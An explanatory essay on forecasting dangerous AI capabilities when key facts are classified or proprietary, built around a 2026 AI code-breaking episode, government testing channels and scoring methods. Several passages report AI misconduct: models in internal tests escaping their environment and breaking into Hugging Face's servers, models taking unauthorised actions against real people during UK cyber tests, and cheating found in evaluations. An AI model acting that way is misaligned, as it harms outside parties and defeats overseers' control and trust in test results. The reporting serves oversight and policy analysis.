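# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities When the Key Facts Are Secret

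## What forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities are not allowed to know

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would let a user, or the system itself, cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Forecasters estimate, in numbers and with dates, when AI systems will have such capabilities. They mostly watch frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies train and test in private before offering them to the public. Governments and companies want the forecasts early because defences take time to put in place. New encryption, for example, usually takes years to reach every bank, phone and power station that uses the old kind.

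Much of the evidence is secret, and secrecy rules usually stop any one person from seeing all of it. Companies know what their unreleased models can do. Governments know some test results, some of what rival states are doing, and a good deal about weapons that they will not discuss. In the second half of 2026, AI models turned out to be good at the mathematics behind code-breaking, and the public found out months after the government did.

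### The code-breaking episode of 2026

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Today's web encryption relies mainly on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. A mathematical discovery can therefore weaken them without anyone breaking into a computer system. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods, relies on different problems, which its designers chose to withstand future quantum computers.

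*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report that names no sources, says that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two government bodies they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The two bodies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

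Outsiders had little information to go on. In June President Trump signed an order to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, but worry about quantum computers was enough to explain it. In July OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public log of AI incidents, recorded that Anthropic's model Claude had found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, a standard cipher, and in a quantum-resistant scheme. No system in use was compromised. A month later DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. A careful reader might have guessed that the government was thinking about code-breaking, but not how capable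 the models had become.

By late November people were spreading rumours that AI models had nearly settled P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces what followed day by day. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. It was separate from the secret discoveries, but it came out two days before the official warning, and people confused the two, as the security researcher Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

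On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and spoke of "a significant threat", as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to move faster. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) noted that the NSA did not specify which systems were at risk. The price of bitcoin plunged while investors tried to work out which ones were.

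Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the core of it in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The two companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

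*The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs, and the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused at the NSA's request. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to stop work in this area and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters story published the same day, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed people who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had come to a standstill in November, and one of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses, and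 give the agency a "first look" at any significant finding.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies (Reuters, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The denial and the reports could both be accurate, because an agency can ask for a halt to one line of mathematics and still maintain that it is not slowing technology down.

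Named institutions are the sources for the discoveries, their disclosure to the government and the official view of the threat, and Britain's cybersecurity agency separately confirmed an undisclosed finding. Several outlets, including the *New York Times* and *The Information*, reported the pause, but they cited only unnamed people, and readers cannot tell whether the outlets spoke to the same few people or to different ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the pause when he said on a podcast that the government had rightly taken it upon itself to decide "who sees what when". His remark is consistent with a pause but does not establish that there was one. VandeHei's claim that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" rests on a single report.

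The accounts also became more definite as people repeated them. The Jerusalem Post's sources described a pause at the NSA's request. A day later, Soghoian cited Reuters for the claim that the NSA had "already shut down" the research.

Meanwhile, outsiders tried to work out what the secret was. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised everyone to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, worked from the NSA's technical guidance. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that this guidance directed operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Valsorda inferred from the choice of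 methods that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from "a reliable source" that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. Valsorda's inference and Schneier's tip are consistent, but nobody without access could say whether they were independent evidence.

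### Classified and proprietary secrets

Two systems of secrecy covered the facts in this episode. A government restricts classified information by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. In the United States, an authorised official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. A clearance means the government has investigated a person's background and judged that it can trust them with information up to one of those levels. Need to know means the person's work requires the particular fact, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

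Some secret facts are also kept in compartments, which are open only to people admitted by name, whatever their clearance. Governments use compartments so that one spy or careless official cannot give everything away. As a result, two analysts with the same clearance may each have half of an answer without knowing that the other half exists.

Proprietary information is information a company keeps secret for commercial or security reasons, often under non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts not to share it. The company decides what to keep secret and can choose to publish it at any time. An employee who leaks it may be fired and sued, and stealing trade secrets can be a crime. The rules for classified information are stricter. Only the government can release it, and US law allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications.

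Breaking secrecy can also bring a penalty that is not in any statute. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the 2026 discoveries are sworn to secrecy, and that if they spoke they would risk losing access to the most significant event of their professional lives. That risk may be enough to deter a working cryptographer. It also explains why the best-informed people often said the least, and why a forecaster should not read much into an expert's silence.

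The two systems are less separate than their definitions suggest. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a theorem that a company's model proves on the company's own machines starts out as the company's secret. But Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government when deciding what to publish. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. If so, that team would function as a compartment without formally being one.

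The clearance rule that Reuters described would go further, since the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant it as a formal requirement or who would enforce it. The rule would greatly affect anyone assembling a group of forecasters, because some of the people who know the models best could no longer discuss this part of their work with uncleared colleagues.

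### Forecasts and how to score them

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to a claim that will turn out true or false by a set date. "AI threatens encryption" is too vague to forecast, but "Before 2027 the US government will announce that AI companies have found weaknesses in encryption now in use" is specific enough. Someone then has to decide whether the claim came true, and that decision is called the question's resolution. This question would have resolved as yes on 2 December 2026.

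The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Imagine two people answering that question in August. One has heard something from inside a company and says 70%. The other follows the news and says 10%. The event happens, so the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.49 and 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Some studies add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version a study uses before comparing numbers.)

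The squaring has a purpose. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster knows, the event has probability p, and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe, without overstating or understating their confidence. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster is honest, and secret information can reduce it. Suppose an event has a 30% chance given public information, which makes the second term 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose also that reading a classified memo would move a sensible forecaster to 90% (with a one in four chance) or to 10% (three in four). In either case the term falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the memo improves the expected score by 0.12 for a reader who uses it perfectly. Real readers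 make mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out whether people with access do forecast better.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless. Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve as yes. A forecaster who says 20% every time is calibrated and scores 0.16. Another says 80% on 20 of the questions, of which 16 resolve as yes, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 do. This forecaster is also calibrated but scores a better 0.07, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Inside information, if it helps at all, should help mainly with telling them apart. Measuring either this skill or calibration takes dozens of settled questions, which is difficult when the rulings may be secret.

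Forecasters commonly use two methods to combine many people's judgments into one number. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price serves as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 30 cents, the market's estimate is roughly 30%, and anyone who believes the true figure is 50% has a reason to buy. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them, by taking a simple average or by giving more weight to people with better records.

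Secrecy makes the choice between a prediction market and a poll matter more. A trader who acts on a secret in an open market moves the price, and everyone watching learns something. Poll organisers can keep individual answers to themselves and publish only the combined figure, or nothing. A market can also be restricted to people with clearance, as one was on a classified network for US intelligence staff, but then nobody else can trade.

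### Four kinds of hidden fact

Suppose a government wants to know when a hostile state will be able to read messages protected by today's elliptic-curve cryptography. Several people each know part of the answer but aren't sharing it.

Companies know what their unreleased models can do. The 2026 discoveries came from such models, and the secrecy around them was at first purely proprietary. This kind of secrecy tends to be temporary because outsiders can test a model once it is released, but the abilities of a model kept in-house can remain unknown. It also matters which details Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold. A forecaster trying to extend a trend needs the date of an attack much more than its method. If a company made a discovery in June and outsiders assume it happened in November, they will place the whole trend five months late. The companies revealed that they made their discoveries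 separately, but not whether they had found the same weaknesses. Still, two laboratories reaching results of this kind within months of each other is some evidence that the ability comes from general progress in the models rather than one company's technique. If that is right, other companies will have it before long.

Forecasters lack information about **government tests and thresholds**. A threshold is the test result at which officials or a company will act, for instance by holding a model back. The NSA has a leading part in the voluntary testing programme, but neither the list of participants nor the scores are public. VandeHei reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. If the report is accurate, released models are a biased sample of the models that exist. A long gap between releases could mean that progress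 has stalled, or that an official blocked a model that was too capable in some area. An outsider who extrapolates from released models alone would mistake the second case for a slowdown, and so take evidence of greater danger as evidence of less.

Hidden **foreign programmes** are even harder to assess, because the foreign state conceals its work and the forecaster's own government conceals what its spies have learned, since revealing the fact could reveal the source. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Foreign states can also gain capabilities by theft. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the American work, and the NSA said on 8 December that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people. A successful theft would put a rival ahead of what its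 own published models suggested. A forecast about a foreign state therefore also needs an estimate of how well American companies guard their computers, and the companies disclose little about that.

The last category is **weapons knowledge**, which is knowledge of what it takes to do the damage, apart from AI. In code-breaking, this includes which algorithms have a weakness, how much computing power an attack needs, and what government code-breakers already knew. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the companies did, and observes that only people with access to classified information can answer. Forecasters need that answer to tell whether the models have caught up with the best secret mathematicians in the field, as they have if the NSA had known for years, or surpassed them, because the public evidence fits both possibilities.

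The problem is starkest for nuclear weapons. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it. A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear bomb, but it can't lawfully find out whether the answer would work without help from weapons scientists who have security clearances.

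## Finding out who holds the facts and how they can be shared

A forecasting team does better if it starts by listing the facts that would change its forecast. For each fact, the team writes down who holds it, how it could lawfully reach a forecaster, and how old it will be by then. A team that starts by asking people for probabilities will get answers from whoever happens to be available.

A forecaster might ask, "Before July 2027, will an AI model break into a well-defended company network without human help?" The people who hold the key facts would include staff at AI companies, the NSA, intelligence analysts who follow Chinese laboratories, and the people who run large networks and know which defences are switched on.

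The team should rank the facts on its list, because every request for access takes time and uses up goodwill. Suppose the current forecast is 30%, as in the earlier example of the classified memo, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.12. Suppose also that another fact, such as a company's hiring plans, would move the forecast only to 35% or 25%, with equal chances. The expected Brier score would then fall from 0.21 to 0.2075, an improvement of 0.0025. The memo improves the score about fifty times as much, so the team should seek it first, even if the hiring plans are easier to get. Nobody knows in advance exactly how much a secret document will change their forecast, but a rough ranking is enough to keep a team from just collecting whatever is easiest to get.

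A list of who holds which facts can be sensitive. A spy could use it to learn which office knows about which weakness, and sometimes even the existence of a compartment is secret. One way to limit this risk is to send the question to each likely holder and ask only whether they have anything that would change the answer. Even a "yes" reveals some information, so the person who collects the replies needs a clearance.

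### The main channels in December 2026

| Channel | What passes | To whom | How late | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Near-finished models, for tests of hacking ability | NSA and other US agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | The company may decline; the government keeps tests and threshold classified |
| Agreements with the US testing centre, CAISI | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Evaluators from across the US government | Before or after release | Most results, from the public |
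| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Access to models; some published results | Institute staff, then the public | Sometimes only weeks after a test | Unpublished results and company secrets |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | The state's emergency services office | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | The full assessment; the public cannot request the summary |
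| EU Code of Practice | Estimates of when models will reach the next level of risk | The EU's AI Office | When a company writes or updates its safety framework | The public may see only a summary |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies | No public deadline | Whatever a member chooses not to share |
| Pentagon contracts | Models and advice on AI strategy | The Defense Department, with some exchange back | During the contract | Most of it, from the public |
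| Reported CIA briefings | Intelligence on China's AI work | Some leading US companies | Unknown | Sources and methods; all of it from the public |
| Company reports | Test results and accounts of incidents | Anyone | At release, or weeks after an incident | Methods, dates, unreleased models |

The delays matter because the models keep improving. Suppose a company's staff first see a capability in March, the government tests a near-finished model in July, and the public gets it in September. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the company's internal models in July can complete tasks twice as long as the model the government is testing can. By September, the internal models can complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as long as the public's model can.

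Real delays can be this long. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers later traced the episode back to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The report was quick and detailed by the standards of most industries, but it came more than three months after the behaviour started.

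### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It created the voluntary testing programme in which the NSA has a leading part, and is separate from that month's order on post-quantum cryptography. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for using it.

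The process starts with classified tests of how well AI models perform advanced hacking and related cyber tasks. Officials also set a threshold on those tests, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. That phrase could refer to deciding where the threshold lies or which models have reached it, and critics have generally read it as covering both. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

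The framework then lets a developer ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get early access so they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose them together. Under the text, the 30 days run up to the partners' access, which may come before public release, although press accounts often describe public release as the endpoint.

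Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a company can train and release a model without taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists gaps that could result: major developers might decline, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

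Companies may feel less free to stay out than the text suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the government, gives this account and adds that nobody had used this export power to control access to an AI model before. A company that saw this might well decide to volunteer. If so, the government would see more models than it would under a purely voluntary scheme, but outsiders can't check because the list of participants is secret.

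The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so this benchmark gives no direct evidence about when models will be able to help make a biological weapon.

### A finished framework that nobody may copy

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

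Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Models under review would be kept in high-security storage, with logs of who opened them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible rather than early versions. This is a drawback for forecasting, because an early version would give the government more warning.

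Even the companies that attended the August meeting are working partly from memory. They had seen and marked up a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, according to another of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, from 9 September. One person described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry, in effect, "you know what I mean". An interviewer can therefore expect honest company staff to give different answers about the rules.

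The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nolan notes that these include the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Anyone can test a published model, so leaving these out hides less than it might seem to. But the framework can't provide an early look at those companies' unreleased work.

On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. It wants records showing the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

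A win would help forecasters only partly, because the group says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The list of participants would show outsiders which companies' release dates might reflect a government review, so they could avoid reading every delay as slow progress. They would still not know what score triggers the review.

### Should the NSA set the threshold and apply it?

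Hickok and others object that an intelligence agency now makes judgments that a civilian body should make in public. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, has made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". They disagree about how much to regulate AI, but all object to rules that outsiders can't read.

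The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark misses some kind of attack, a dangerous model will pass and be recorded as safe. Forecasters who later use that record to estimate how fast capabilities are growing will repeat the error.

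The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It concedes that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks the existing contracts make that manageable.

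The proposal deals better with the companies' influence than with the NSA's. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. One of the centres the federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long worked for the NSA itself. An assessor may hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's test is bad. Still, adding a second group of experts who had seen the tests would be a clear improvement, and it would give the government more people to recruit as cleared forecasters.

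There are still good reasons to keep the thresholds secret. Hickok (2026), though otherwise sharply critical in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. Some test items may rely on unpatched software flaws. A published test also becomes less reliable because developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a company that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it.

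None of those reasons applies strongly to the list of participants, the time limits or the complaints procedure. The sensible line seems close to the one Protect Democracy drew, which keeps the tests and thresholds secret and the procedure public. Forecasters without clearances would then have to ask about something other than the threshold.

### Government testers

The order did not replace the agreements that AI companies already had with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations by then, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can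 measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

So CAISI is an obvious place for a government forecaster to start. It has been less useful to the public since June, when, according to Hickok, the administration asked it to stop publishing reports of its assessments.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models by agreement with their developers, still publishes some of what it finds. In early August 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safety filters. It also explained that the 19 actions came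 from a few connected behaviours, which helps forecasters avoid counting one event many times. For now, a forecaster in Washington without a security clearance may learn more about American models from the British institute than from the US Commerce Department.

### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their own models, which most other channels miss. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The law requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are broadly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure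 more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, through such routes as weapons assistance or a model escaping its developer's control.

The summaries give the company's own view of its models, and an emergency services office might not have staff who can challenge it. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, but the office may pass them to the federal government, so a federal forecasting team should ask for them. The law also requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but Axios found that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

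The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for their own forecasts, which are even closer to what forecasters want. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk for their models and estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

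So the AI Office in Brussels should be receiving forecasts of dangerous capabilities from the people who know the models best. These forecasts are hard to compare because each company defines its own tiers, and one company's "2027" may refer to a much less dangerous model than another's "2028". A company might also prefer to give a late date if it expects an early one to bring more scrutiny. The code has no scoring rule, so a signatory that is wrong every year faces no penalty for the inaccuracy itself. An official could fix part of this with fairly little work by keeping the old estimates and checking them against later models. Not every company takes part. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

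### Companies telling each other, and spies telling companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI safety. In March 2025 its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company finds that its model can suddenly do something alarming, the others can check whether theirs can too. That comparison would help a forecaster judge whether the ability is specific to one company or a result of general progress.

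But the Forum's members are competitors, and disclosing a new capability often reveals a commercial lead. They probably share flaws and threats more readily than surprising new abilities. Outsiders cannot measure this because the Forum does not publish a log of what members share.

Companies also share information with governments through defence contracts. The Intercept (2026) obtained four Pentagon agreements with AI companies and found an "information sharing" provision in each. The companies provide their best language models and also help to "inform" the department's strategy on frontier AI, in the words of the agreement with Google. Their advice may be candid, but as suppliers they have a commercial interest in that strategy.

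On 8 December 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis about China's AI work with leading American companies. The newspaper, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), called this an apparent break with a long-standing policy that American spy agencies do not give private companies foreign trade secrets to help them compete. A Russian state-owned news agency's summary of the same article, ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), adds that the CIA set up a special unit to do this and that the recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Both accounts rely on one newspaper story based on unnamed officials, so they count as one report.

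If the story is right, a few company employees now know something about both American and Chinese laboratories, which makes them unusually valuable forecasters. But a government team that consults them may count the same intelligence twice. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese laboratory will reach some capability within a year. It then receives a CIA report that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. Next, an expert at an AI company tells the team the same thing. If the team treats this as equally strong, independent evidence, the odds rise to 9:4, or about 69%. But if the expert learned it from a CIA briefing on that report, the estimate should stay at 43%.

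The usual remedy is to ask each source where the belief came from, but here the expert may not be allowed to answer. Someone with access to both the briefing records and the forecast therefore has to check the belief's origin, and should do so before anyone combines the numbers.

### Asset gain

All of these channels move a fact from someone who knows it to someone who doesn't. But sometimes nobody knows the fact yet, because it exists only once two secrets are combined. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the result "asset gain", an increase in capability from combining a model with special assets that its developers and testers did not have. The asset might be a file of undisclosed software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens, specialised hardware, or the knowledge of nuclear weapons scientists.

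An invented example shows why neither the company nor the government can see the combined effect alone. Suppose a skilled team attempts 40 tasks that involve breaking into networks and completes 4. With the company's new model, it completes 10. With a government file of secret software flaws but no model, it completes 12. If the two gains added up, the team would complete 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 tasks with both. But suppose it actually completes 30, because the model can adapt every flaw in the file to every network it encounters, which no human team has time to do.

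The company can measure the 4 and the 10, and the government can measure the 4 and the 12. Even if they compared those results honestly, they would expect about 18. They can find the 30 only by testing the model and the file together.

The size of such gains in practice is very uncertain. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, equivalent to about five years of growth if training compute grew fourfold a year. But that research did not use state secrets, and a gain on one task may not carry over to another. Goemans and colleagues think these gains are harder to forecast than those from extra computing power or better software tools, which outsiders can experiment with. Even estimating today's gain, or "nowcasting", is difficult.

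They also consider the objection that the underlying model limits what any addition can achieve, so a weak model may remain weak even with an excellent file. That is a reason to track both the model and the file, and to repeat the combined test whenever a much better model appears, because a file that added little before could then add a great deal.

Governments can already run some of these tests. CAISI's agreements, for example, allow testing in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Officials may therefore discover some combinations simply by using the models. Sharing the results is harder. Company staff without clearances can't learn them, so they can't strengthen the model's safeguards against the uses discovered or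 predict how the next model will do. The officials who know the results may know nothing about the next model.

A few people with clearances inside each company would help. A rule that lets the government release a single ratio while keeping the file secret would also help. In this example, the ratio would be three times as many tasks with the file as without it. An agency may refuse because the ratio reveals a little about how good the file is. Goemans and colleagues also warn that restricted assets differ so much that results from one are hard to generalise. A forecaster could learn almost nothing about pathogen data from a ratio for software flaws.

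Foreign governments have their own secret files. One of them could download an open-weight model, combine it with those files on its own computers, and find a capability that no American company or agency has measured.

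## Writing questions that can be asked, settled and scored in secret

A team that knows who holds the facts still has to decide exactly what to ask. Two honest people could look at the same evidence and disagree about the answer to the earlier example, "Before July 2027, will an AI model break into a well-defended company network without human help?" One could say it happened in November 2026, when an OpenAI model took over a hardened network in a British government test. The other could reply that the network was a simulation and that nobody was defending it.

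### From a worry to a question

To be settled, a question must specify a threat, a measurable sign of that threat, a threshold, a date and who will rule on the outcome. The threat here is that a criminal or hostile state uses a model to take control of, for example, an electricity company's network while security staff are monitoring it. Forecasters can't wait for such an attack, because the victim may keep it secret and investigators may never establish how much of the work the model did. They need an earlier sign, which could be the result of a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that people or models can practise attacking.

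*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international meeting of AI scientists, notes that risk thresholds are often measurable indicators such as test results. Participants at a roundtable in Washington, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk and preferred thresholds based on what a system can do in operation. Whether a system can take over a whole network is closer to that kind of threshold than whether it can answer exam questions about hacking.

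Most of the work in writing a question is defining the threshold. Suppose a model succeeds in one run out of ten on average, and one success is enough for a yes. The same model would produce a yes 65% of the time with ten runs and 96% of the time with thirty, so the question has to fix the number of runs. It also has to fix the computing budget, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising it changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the field seems to be moving. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the rules should specify whether a shortcut counts.

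A question's closing date needs similar care, because a result may be published weeks after the test. AISI tested the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November and published the result on 1 December. A question that closed on 30 November would have resolved as "yes" for anyone with access to the unpublished result and "no" for everyone else. Sometimes there is no test at all. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people in the summer, and it could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a question had no fallback for such a pause, the lack of results would have counted as evidence that models were weak.

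With these points settled, the example might read:

> Will one AI model take full control of a simulated company network in at least five runs out of a set of ten that begins before 1 July 2027? The network must have no deliberately planted way in, and a live security team must be trying to stop the intruder. The model starts with an ordinary employee's login and has its safeguards off. Each run may cost up to $1,000, and no human may help the model. A success that depends on a mistake in the test's setup does not count. Three people who are not forecasting will rule by 30 September 2027. If nobody runs such a test, the question is void.

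This wording is long and awkward, but most of its clauses address disputes that have come up in practice. A shorter question would ask whether a company will declare that its model has crossed the company's own threshold. OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold partly as a model's ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Its preliminary finding was that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. That finding is reasonable for deciding how carefully to guard a model, but a forecaster can't be scored on it unless the question specifies in advance how to count "cannot rule out".

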